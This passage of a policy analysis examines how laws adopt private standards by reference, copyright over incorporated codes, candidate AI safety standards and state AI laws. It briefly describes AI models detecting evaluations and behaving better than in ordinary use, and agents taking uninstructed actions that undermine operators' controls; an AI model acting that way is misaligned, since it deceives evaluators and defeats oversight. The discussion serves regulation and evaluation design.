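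The wording of the legislature's reference determines whether a private body can change the law. It cannot do so through a static reference, which adopts a fixed version of a text. Postell and May explain that courts in most states treat such a reference as if the legislature had enacted the text itself, so the legislature has not delegated any power.

Courts in several states have rejected laws that refer to future versions of an outside text. Arizona's supreme court struck down a welfare law in 1978 because it defined fraud by reference to federal and state rules that officials could change after the law passed. In 1995, Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a law that tied the state's prevailing wage to rates set by the US Department of Labor. That ruling gives Oklahoma's building commission a reason to specify a particular printing of the International Building Code.

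Those two cases involved texts written by governments, but courts have also struck down laws that relied on private texts. In 1980, Kansas's supreme court struck down a rule that pharmacists must have graduated from a college accredited by a private organisation. More recently, Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected a law that made doctors rate injured workers' disabilities using guides from the American Medical Association. The law had called for the most recent edition, so the association could affect workers' benefits by revising its book. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the second printing of the sixth edition, from April 2009. Courts have upheld this static reference, but it tied the law to a text that was already nine years old.

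Still, dynamic references are valid in some states. Most states uphold licensing laws that rely on private organisations, even though those organisations can change their requirements. But many state courts rule out references to future federal law in advance. Rossi's *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law* examines this approach critically.

Federal agencies have less choice, because when an agency incorporates a publication into a regulation, the reference "is limited to the edition of the publication that is approved", under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). The agency must state the title, date and edition, and must publish a notice to change the reference, according to the rule reprinted in Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022). This rule governs how agencies publish their regulations. It does not bind Congress or the states, or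 show that the Constitution forbids dynamic references.

### "As amended" in Minnesota

In 2021, Minnesota's pollution agency adopted California's emission standards for new cars by reference, "as amended". An association of car dealers sued, arguing that any future change in California, however drastic, would automatically become law in Minnesota.

Minnesota's court of appeals upheld the rule in January 2023, but only after reading "as amended" narrowly. As Chief Judge Segal (2023) explained in *Minnesota Automobile Dealers Association v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, the agency had told the public that only "minor housekeeping updates" would take effect automatically. California had historically put major changes in new sections, which Minnesota's rule did not mention. The court adopted the agency's reading and added that Minnesota would have to go through its own rulemaking to adopt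 a major change even if California put it in a section the rule already mentioned.

The court agreed with the dealers that a broader reading could make the clause an improper delegation. It declined to say in advance what would count as major.

Earlier Minnesota cases reached different results. In 1971, the state's supreme court held that the legislature could not delegate its powers to any outside agency, even Congress. But that case was about taxes, which the state constitution specially protects, and the court recognised an exception for laws that help to carry out national programmes uniformly. In 1984, the court allowed a state loan programme to use the federal definition of a small business "as amended from time to time", partly because a state agency still decided who got a loan.

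The 2023 ruling would give only limited help to a state that wanted to adopt an AI standard "as amended". Federal law let Minnesota choose between the national car standards and standards identical to California's, so it had a strong reason to keep up with California's changes. California's standards also came from a public agency. A state adopting a private AI standard would probably have neither advantage. New editions of an AI standard might well add tests or lower the level of risk that a developer may accept, and such changes would be hard to describe as routine updates.

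A state could still let corrections of typing errors and broken cross-references take effect automatically and decide on all other changes itself. With such a clause, Oklahoma would not have had to leave out the ICC's corrections. The state would need to define "correction" carefully, since a developer facing a penalty would have a strong incentive to argue that the change was major.

### When an agency keeps the final say

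The Supreme Court considered a private company's role in regulation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, makes the financial projections that the FCC uses to set the rate telecommunications companies pay.

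The challengers argued that Congress had given too much power to the FCC, and that the FCC had passed its power to the company. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company "only for non-binding advice", according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. The Court also held that two lawful delegations do not become unlawful when combined, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*.

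Congress could authorise an agency to set AI safety rules through ordinary adoption by reference. The agency could let a private body draft the rules, as long as the agency decided whether to adopt them. Some federal agencies already supervise private regulators in a similar way, by approving their rules.

The ruling gives much less support to dynamic references, because nobody in government decides whether to accept each revision. The power to repeal the reference does not show that the legislature keeps control, because a legislature can repeal any law that delegates power, including one like the coal law that the Court rejected in 1936. Repeal also takes time, and companies would have to obey the revision in the meantime. State courts also interpret their own constitutions and may be stricter than the Supreme Court.

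### Updating without a dynamic reference

A legislature can keep a static reference and still make updates fairly quick, most simply by giving an agency the power to adopt new editions without a new statute. For uncontroversial changes, federal agencies can sometimes skip the usual round of proposal and comments by using a direct final rule. The agency publishes the change with an effective date and withdraws it if anyone files a serious objection. This would work well for small revisions to an AI standard but much less well for a costly new test, because a single developer's objection could force the agency back to the slower procedure.

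Congress worked around this problem for toys in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. A revision of ASTM's toy safety standard becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. Updates therefore take effect by default, but a public body has a chance to block each one. That seems easier to defend than a purely dynamic reference, though a state court might still object that an agency has not made a decision if it simply lets the deadline pass.

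An equivalency clause, like the one in the IBC, allows newer tests without changing the law. An official can let a developer use a newer test than the one in the adopted edition after finding that it is at least as good. The legislature has already authorised this in the adopted text, so the standards body gains no power to change anyone's duties.

Agencies can also issue guidance about how they will enforce an old edition. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, does not normally penalise an employer for following a newer consensus standard instead of the agency's own rule, provided that the newer standard protects workers at least as well. An AI regulator could take the same approach as soon as a new edition came out.

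However, neither guidance nor an equivalency decision can impose a new duty. They help a company that wants to do something newer or better than the adopted edition requires. If researchers discover a new danger and the standards body adds a test for it, a company can skip the test until the government adopts the new edition.

Canada is more permissive. Its Statutory Instruments Act, as amended in 2015, allows federal regulators to incorporate an outside document either as it stands on a particular date or "as it is amended from time to time". The regulator must make sure the document is accessible, and nobody can be punished for breaking a rule in it if the document was not accessible at the time. Regulators face tighter limits on incorporating documents they wrote themselves, since they could otherwise avoid the normal procedure for making regulations.

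An American state could copy these protections to make a dynamic reference fairer to the people it binds, but they would not settle whether the reference was valid. Canada's Parliament can delegate its powers broadly, so a statute was enough to remove most doubts there. In an American state, the objection is based on the constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot override.

### Who owns the text of the law

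Canada requires documents to be accessible, but they don't have to be free. In the United States, too, people sometimes have to pay to read the law. A federal regulation requires dressers to meet an ASTM standard so that they don't tip over onto children. A copy of the standard costs $99, according to Jarratt's *An Updated Pro Codes Act*. ASTM also lets people read it online for free, but no law requires it to. People can also inspect a copy at a federal office in or near Washington, which is enough to satisfy the legal requirement that incorporated texts be "reasonably available". Another incorporated standard, on prescription drug data, requires a subscription that costs $825 a year.

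Sometimes people can't get the text of a standard that has been incorporated into law, even if they are willing to pay for it. In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2004, neither the trial judge nor the lawyers could find the text of one such safety standard, so the judge could not determine what a company owed for fire-prevention equipment.

One possible solution is to end the copyright when a government adopts the text. Two Texas towns had adopted a private model building code. Peter Veeck posted the towns' codes on his non-commercial website, and the model code's publisher told him to stop. In 2002, the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled for Veeck, holding that "as law, the model codes enter the public domain". The Congressional Research Service identifies two grounds for the decision. Earlier Supreme Court cases had held that nobody can own the law. The adopted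 code had also become a fact about what the law in those towns was, and copyright does not protect facts.

Six judges dissented in *Veeck*, and two other appeals courts had ruled in the 1990s that private texts kept their copyright despite their use in law. One case concerned a guide to used-car prices that state law used for insurance payouts. The court worried that ending the copyright could amount to taking private property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The other case concerned a list of medical procedures that doctors had to use for Medicare claims, and the court noted warnings from non-profit standards bodies that they could not continue without copyright.

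In a 2020 case about Georgia's annotated statutes, the Supreme Court held that copyright does not cover what judges and legislators write as part of their official duties. Because this rule depends on who wrote the text, it does not clearly help people who want to copy a privately written standard. Since then, courts have mostly avoided the question of ownership and asked whether the copying was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. European courts have also considered free access to standards, under different law.

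### Fair use and its four factors

To decide whether a use is fair, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use can be fair even if not every factor favors it.

Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that campaigns for free access to the law, won on fair use grounds in 2023. ASTM and other standards bodies had sued it ten years earlier for posting their standards online. A trial court found that posting 184 of the 217 standards in dispute was fair use, including every standard that a government had incorporated word for word, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court thought it common sense that free copies would reduce demand for ASTM's own, but the evidence of actual losses was unclear and the other fair use factors favoured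 Public.Resource.Org. Unlike *Veeck*, this decision left the copyright in place, so ASTM could still sue someone who copied the same standards for a purpose that did not qualify as fair use.

UpCodes is a harder case because it is a business. Anyone with an account can read the incorporated standards on its site for free, but it charges for bookmarks, annotations and AI tools. In April 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, still found that UpCodes was likely to succeed with a fair use defence.

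According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court distinguished ASTM's aim of improving industry practice from UpCodes' aim of informing people about the law. The commercial nature of UpCodes' business did not outweigh this difference in purpose, because customers were paying for the tools and not for the standards themselves. The standards were also factual and had become part of the law, which favoured UpCodes. UpCodes had copied them in full, but the court considered that reasonable because builders had to comply with them in full.

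The effect on the market was less clear. A free copy on UpCodes could replace one that ASTM sells, but UpCodes posted only the versions cited in the IBC, and ASTM had since revised most of them. The judges did not know whether free copies of the old versions reduced sales of the new ones, or what share of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that copying the same text should not count as a new use just because the copier claims a lofty purpose. The criticism is fair because a contractor may read the standard for the same reason on UpCodes's website as on ASTM's. But a contractor in Philadelphia needs the version the city adopted, and the more often ASTM revises its standards, the less that version competes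 with ASTM's latest standards.

The court decided only that a judge had been entitled to refuse ASTM's request for an order taking the standards down during the lawsuit. The case continues, and the standards can stay online for now, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026). Better evidence of lost sales could still change the result.

### The Pro Codes Act

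Congress could settle part of this dispute by passing the Pro Codes Act, a bipartisan bill. The act would let a standards body keep its copyright after a government adopts its text, if the body posts the adopted parts online for anyone to read free. The body could require readers to create an account, and it would not have to let them print or download anything.

The NFPA strongly supports the bill. In *Statement of Jim Pauley*, its president, Jim Pauley (2026), told a House subcommittee on 21 April that the NFPA already lets people read its incorporated codes for free and that professionals pay less than $170 for a code. In his view, the real dispute is about companies that want to make money from the NFPA's work. He also said the litigation had produced no genuine evidence of anyone suffering because they could not read an incorporated standard. The missing fire-safety standard in the 2004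 case suggests that people are sometimes harmed this way, though perhaps not often.

Libraries and public-access groups oppose the bill because they want people to be able to do more than read the standards. At the same hearing, Jonathan Band, a lawyer for a library coalition, agreed that the bill would create a two-tier system in which people who can pay get better access to the law. Band suggested that governments print standards directly in their legal codes, according to ARL Policy Notes' *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* (2026). Jarratt prefers a stronger version of the bill that would allow downloading and printing and require no account.

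Some standards bodies oppose the bill for the opposite reason. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes standards for boilers, cranes and nuclear plants, mainly for use by industry. Its general counsel, John Delli Venneri (2026), pointed out in *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* that ASME cannot stop a government from citing its work. If even one local official cited a standard, ASME would have to publish it for free or lose the copyright. He argued that this might be an unconstitutional taking of property. ASME has a better case than the ICC and NFPA, which write codes for governments to adopt, especially if a law cites an ASME standard only in passing.

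The bill might not end the lawsuits, because it deals with whether the copyright exists. UpCodes could still argue fair use, and public-access groups could still argue that the Constitution gives people a right to read and share the law.

An earlier version received 248 votes to 127 in the House in July 2024, two short of the two-thirds required under an expedited procedure, according to Congress Docket's *On Motion to Suspend the Rules and Pass, as Amended* (2024). At the end of the April 2026 hearing, Darrell Issa, the bill's lead House sponsor, said the committee would go on to consider it with a substitute text. PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act* (2025) lists the House bill, introduced in June 2025, as in committee, and PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) lists the Senate version, introduced in March 2026, at the same stage. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before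 its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Who pays for the next edition

ASTM's accounts show why standards bodies take these cases seriously. The legal scholar Emily Bremer (2013) reports that ASTM earned about $35.4 million from selling publications in 2010, roughly two-thirds of its $54 million in operating revenue. Membership fees brought in only $2.1 million. Many of its standards made no profit, so a few popular ones paid for the rest.

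If free copies cut ASTM's sales of its standards, it would have to find the money elsewhere or write fewer standards. Much higher membership fees would discourage small companies and consumer groups from taking part, which would leave more of the drafting to large firms. ASTM could instead charge for training, certification or better software, and UpCodes' business suggests some people will pay for useful tools even when the text is free. Nobody has yet shown in court how much income is at stake.

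Governments could also pay standards bodies to make their standards free to read. The Department of Homeland Security gave ASTM a flat fee so that anyone could download a standard for emergency workers that normally cost $36. Bremer warns that if this became common, standards bodies might become dependent on the agencies that use their work. Simply requiring free access can also cause problems. In 2012, Congress barred the federal pipeline regulator from incorporating any new document that was not free online. The regulator was updating its safety rules at the time, and by that autumn it had still not found a way to comply.

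A body funded by AI companies could easily afford to give its standard away, since its members would already have paid for the drafting and would probably want other companies to use it. But it would depend on the companies that the standard was meant to restrain. Pauley calls industry funding "an obvious conflict of interest". The NFPA has its own reasons to say so, since it depends on sales, and the steel industry's campaign against plastic conduit shows that selling codes doesn't keep companies from influencing them. Even so, ASTM can lose one customer without much harm, whereas a body with five large funders could lose a fifth of its budget if one of them disliked a draft.

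This would matter even if a legislature avoided the delegation problem by adopting one fixed edition. Its vote would make the text valid law but would not undo any concessions the standards body had made to keep its funders. Before considering a standard, legislators could at least require the body to disclose who paid for it and how much.

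## Which AI safety standards could a law adopt?

In late 2026, a legislature adopting an AI safety standard could choose from at least half a dozen texts. None is as complete as the IBC. Most were written as guidance, without the expectation that governments would enforce them word for word.

### What a text needs before a law can adopt it

The ICC faces a similar choice when it decides which outside standards its codes may cite. A cited standard is as enforceable as the code itself, so under ICC guidance it should be equally "clear, direct and enforceable" (International Code Council, 2020). A policy revision described in *ICC Seeks Input on Council Policy 28 Code Development* (2015) would also require the standard to be written and maintained through a consensus process. Anyone who proposes new wording for a code must put it in "mandatory terms", according to *The International Code Council's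 New Code Development Process* (PHCPPros).

These rules, along with the legal reasons for preferring static references, suggest four tests for an AI standard:

- **Dated edition.** People need to know exactly which text is law.
- **Mandatory wording.** A reader should be able to tell duties from advice.
- **Checkable criteria.** An outsider should be able to decide whether a company complies without relying on the company's own judgement.
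- **Open drafting.** People other than the regulated companies should have had a real part in writing the text.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to it, according to NeuralTrust's *NIST AI RMF Implementation Guide*. The framework is voluntary and free to read, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it.

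NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Each contains a list of outcomes, such as having a policy or assigning a responsibility. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that the suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist". That is sensible advice for a company, but it would make compliance hard for an inspector to check. NIST is also revising the framework, so a state that adopted version 1.0 now might soon have an outdated text.

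The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Experts from many countries drafted it, and national standards bodies voted on the draft. It is a management standard, like the environmental standard ISO 14001, and requires an organisation to set a policy for its AI systems, assess and treat their risks, consider their effects on people, and audit its own work.

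The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 use the word "shall", and independent auditors can certify an organisation against them. A certificate covers the organisation's management system, not any particular model. ISO sells the text, so a state that adopted it could face the same disputes over access and copyright that ASTM's standards have caused.

### Texts from the AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes free technical reports on how its members manage severe risks. One of them, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, covers tests of whether a model could help someone develop weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, or could act dangerously by itself. The report is a self-described "snapshot" of emerging practice across the industry. It is useful background for someone drafting a standard, but it sets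 no requirements for developers.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The research organisation METR compared such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include commitments to stop deploying a model, or even developing it, if it gains a dangerous capability before suitable protections are ready. Companies also state when they will test their models and how they plan to update the policy.

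Developers strengthened protections under their own frameworks after recent models crossed capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). These frameworks resemble a building code more than NIST's framework does in that a test result leads to a specific duty.

But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite its framework. An outside audit does not remove this problem. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that the proposed audits would test each developer only against its own framework. A state could instead make one company's framework binding on everyone, but that company's competitors would have good reason to object.

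A common text could avoid this. METR (2025) lists what a framework should contain to satisfy European and Californian rules, and gives example methods where those rules are general. OpenAI proposed international standards in September (Curi, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating a standards body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

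### Government work on frontier models and agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started a programme on technical best practice on 12 October 2026 because, in its view, AI progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, especially risks that arise while a model is still in development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and is not trying to impose requirements. The programme has not yet produced anything a law could adopt, though it may eventually.

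The US government has moved faster on AI agents, systems that can take a series of actions with little supervision. In October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, preserving evidence and notifying the government.

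This document also defines a "control incident", roughly as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A state could adopt this definition without adopting all ten practices, and require developers to report every such incident by a deadline. Developers might still argue about which actions were "significant".

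Another NIST text would help lawmakers mostly with vocabulary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the harm, with comments due by 18 December. Lawmakers could use the classification to specify which types of attack a law requires protection against.

The state would still need to check the terminology. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but existing legal definitions remain the same for now. A state whose law refers to AI would probably have to amend it to say that the two terms mean the same thing.

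More detailed standards for agents may follow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends prescriptive standards and a system for accrediting the auditors who would check them. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such standards, but insurers have good reason to want requirements they can verify before they cover someone's losses.

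The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models is not a candidate, because the public cannot read it. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### How the texts do on the four tests

| Text | Dated edition | Mandatory wording | Checkable criteria | Open drafting |
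|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, version 1.0 (2023) | No | Few | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, 2023 | Yes | Mostly whether procedures exist and staff follow them | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Separate reports, no overall edition | No | Few | No, an industry body writes them |
| Developers' own frameworks | Yes, but the company can replace them | Partly | Some, using the company's own thresholds | No |
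| AISI programme | No standard yet | – | – | Planned, with industry and governments |
| Agent incident practices | Yes, version 1.0 (2026) | No | Some | Three government agencies wrote them |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of these texts that a state could adopt today with few changes to the wording. A legislature can fix some of the other failures itself by naming a date and changing "should" to "shall", but adding criteria that an outsider can check is much harder.

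### A stair and a risk tolerance

Under section 1011.5.2 of the 2021 IBC, stair riser heights (the vertical distance from one step to the next) "shall be 7 inches (178 mm) maximum and 4 inches (102 mm) minimum". An inspector can check this with a tape measure, and a second inspector should reach the same answer. A riser of 7½ inches fails even if the builder thinks it is safe, unless an exception applies, such as the one for stairs inside homes.

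Under Govern 1.3, one of the outcomes in NIST's framework, an organisation should have "processes, procedures, and practices" for deciding how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". NIST reproduces this wording in a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001.

An inspector could decide whether a developer had such a procedure and whether its staff used it. A developer with nothing in writing would fail. But suppose one company accepts a 1% chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon, and another accepts a one-in-a-million chance. Both could pass if they wrote down their tolerances and followed their procedures. The clause would give the inspector no basis for telling the first company that its tolerance was too high.

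ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess and treat risks, but lets it set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. NIST matches these sections of the standard with Govern 1.3 of its AI Risk Management Framework.

A legislature could make some of these clauses stricter by adding numbers. For example, Govern 1.5 lets an organisation decide how often to review its risk management. An amendment could require a review every 90 days, and an inspector could check the dates. This would make it easier to catch a company that neglected its procedures, but it would not limit how dangerous a model could be.

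### Why the missing numbers are hard to supply

To set such a limit, a legislature would need an agreed way to measure the danger. The industry's own experts don't think one exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature".

Khan found the same gap throughout OpenAI's proposed federal law. No agreed method exists for evaluating whether a model could escape human control, how far AI is improving itself, or even how much a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The proposal also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and would leave a government centre to develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate.

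On 24 November 2026, NIST's announcement *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July, but that its members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents. A state that adopted a test now would therefore be choosing among methods that the main testing bodies have not settled on.

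Even a well-designed test can make a model look safer than it is if the model detects signs of the test and behaves better than it does in ordinary use. Regulators met a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Measuring a stair for a building code doesn't carry this risk, because the stair's height doesn't change during an inspection.

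Tests can also become less reliable once their questions are public. The questions can end up in the data that companies use to train new models, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. NIST tries to avoid this in its new evaluation platform by using data that is not otherwise available, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

Licensing exams already combine public laws with secret questions. For AI safety tests, a state could likewise adopt a published method and passing score while an independent body kept the questions private and replaced them regularly. The developer would know what it had to achieve without being able to train its model on the answers. The difficulty would be showing that each new set of questions was as hard as the last.

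Choosing the passing score would be harder still. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Engineers can estimate both fairly well for many building failures, because buildings fail often enough to study. The probability of an AI catastrophe that has never happened is largely a matter of judgement. A legislature could still set a passing score, but it would have little evidence about how much that score would improve safety.

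Testing also has technical limits. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, notes that testing provides no formal guarantees and that researchers lack good measures of how much of a system's behaviour a set of tests covers. Mathematical verification can provide guarantees, but it is very difficult to apply to large systems. The workshop's participants did not agree on a single definition of safety, since the same action can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

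These problems make it risky to rely on one inspection before a model's release. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure. A standard would probably need requirements that apply after release, and these are often procedural.

### Standards without numerical limits

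Defenders of management standards can reply that many safety rules work without a number like the one for stairs. For example, federal rules for chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances require companies to analyse hazards, train workers and investigate accidents, but mostly set no limit on the remaining risk. A plant's operator knows far more about its equipment than legislators do, and a fixed limit could miss the hazards that matter most at that plant.

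Banking shows how an outsider can check such procedures. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners assessing a bank's AI systems. It covers subjects including testing, performance monitoring, documentation and independent audit (OCC, 2026). Examiners confirm that a bank has a policy and can also question whether the policy suits the bank's risks. If it does not, the regulator can order changes.

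The same approach could make a management standard for AI more demanding. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has proposed that each assessment of a high-risk AI system end in a written conclusion about that system. The conclusion would record the evidence, the limits of the testing, the remaining risks, who accepted them and what changes would require a new assessment. An inspector could learn much more by comparing this record with the system in use than by reading a general policy.

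Medicine offers some evidence that better practices can save lives, though developing them requires good data. Trout and colleagues describe how researchers pooled malpractice claims about anaesthesia and used them to develop best practices, which helped sharply reduce deaths. AI agents may cause enough ordinary accidents for people to learn from in the same way, especially if companies share incident data. This approach would work badly for catastrophes, because waiting for a large enough sample would do too much harm.

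The reply therefore supports adopting a management standard for common failures, and perhaps as a first step for severe ones. But that approach depends on a regulator with the skill to judge a developer's decisions and the power to see its evidence. AISI has much of the skill, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A state that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without giving a regulator that power could hardly tell whether a developer with tidy records had a safe model.

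## How do American AI laws already refer to outside standards?

At least six states have passed AI laws that refer to outside standards, but none adopts a standard the way Oklahoma adopts the IBC. Some reward companies for following a standard, while others only require companies to explain how they use standards in general. The table ranks these laws, and two bills with different designs, by how much force they give outside standards, from most to least. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, whoever built it.

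| Law or bill | Role of the outside standard | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| New York S 1169 (bill) | Risk policies must conform to NIST's framework or a standard the attorney general names | It breaks the law |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced before it took effect) | Deployers' risk programmes must align with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework | It breaks the law |
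| Washington HB 2157 (bill) | Following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 creates a presumption of conformity | It loses the presumption |
| Texas HB 149 | Following NIST's framework or another recognised one provides a defence | It loses the defence |
| Montana SB 212 | Deployers in critical infrastructure must consider outside standards | It breaks the law only if it never considered them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must explain how they incorporate standards, and an outside auditor checks their compliance | Nothing, unless its own framework promised to follow the standard |
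| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must explain how they incorporate standards | Nothing, unless its own framework promised to follow the standard |

### A duty to follow a framework

Colorado came closest to making an outside AI framework binding. Its 2024 Act would have required deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to have a "risk management policy and program". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the programme would have had to align with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

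The Act also offered an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the other side proves a violation. Companies could use it if they complied with a recognised framework, but deployers would have had to prove that they qualified, according to HR Dive. The original bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), tied the defence to a framework "that the bill or the attorney general designates" and also expected companies to look for violations and correct them. A deployer would therefore have had to follow a framework, and doing so would have helped protect it if it broke another part of the Act.

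None of this took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as much narrower and focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The state working group that proposed the revisions had removed the references to outside frameworks, and the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions none.

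The new duties are easier to check. For example, if an automated system contributes to a decision against someone, such as a refused loan, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. An inspector can check that deadline by comparing two dates, which is much easier than it would have been to judge whether a company's programme "aligned" with NIST's framework. But because Colorado replaced the law so early, nobody knows how well a duty to follow an AI framework would have worked.

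New York's S 1169 would similarly require both developers and deployers to have a risk management policy that conforms to NIST's framework or to another standard the attorney general designates. This is the closest of these designs to building-code adoption, because a public official decides which other standards count. The attorney general could designate a standard with clear requirements and specify a dated edition, but companies could avoid that stricter standard by following NIST's framework instead.

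### Defences and presumptions

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives an affirmative defence to developers and deployers that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised framework, but it does not require anyone to follow NIST's. The defence is a good incentive for companies that expect the state to examine their conduct, but it gives those that think they will never be caught much less reason to pay for compliance.

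Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A deployer that follows another standard of similar rigour could also earn a rebuttable presumption, which the other side can defeat with evidence.

A defence and a presumption differ mostly in who has to prove what. With a defence, the state proves a violation and the company then has to prove that it followed the framework. If the law instead grants a presumption, the company only has to show that it followed the standard, and the state must then prove that the company still broke the law. A presumption therefore helps the company more and makes the quality of the standard more important. If the standard has few checkable requirements, a company could earn the presumption with good paperwork, and the state would have to find the evidence of what went wrong.

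Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would create a safe harbour from product liability lawsuits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would describe the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

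These bills would let the industry influence the legal test for its own liability. If every major developer skips an expensive safety test, skipping it arguably becomes industry practice. A named standard, written through an open process, would at least give outsiders a chance to object before someone gets hurt.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. An Illinois company's protection from liability could then depend on rules that no American legislature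 had voted on.

### Duties to consider or explain

Montana's requirement applies only to deployers that use AI in critical infrastructure. They must have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. A deployer could probably comply by reading a standard, rejecting it and recording the reasons. An investigator might still find that record useful after an accident.

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main duties concern catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

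The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company that followed no outside standard could probably comply by explaining why.

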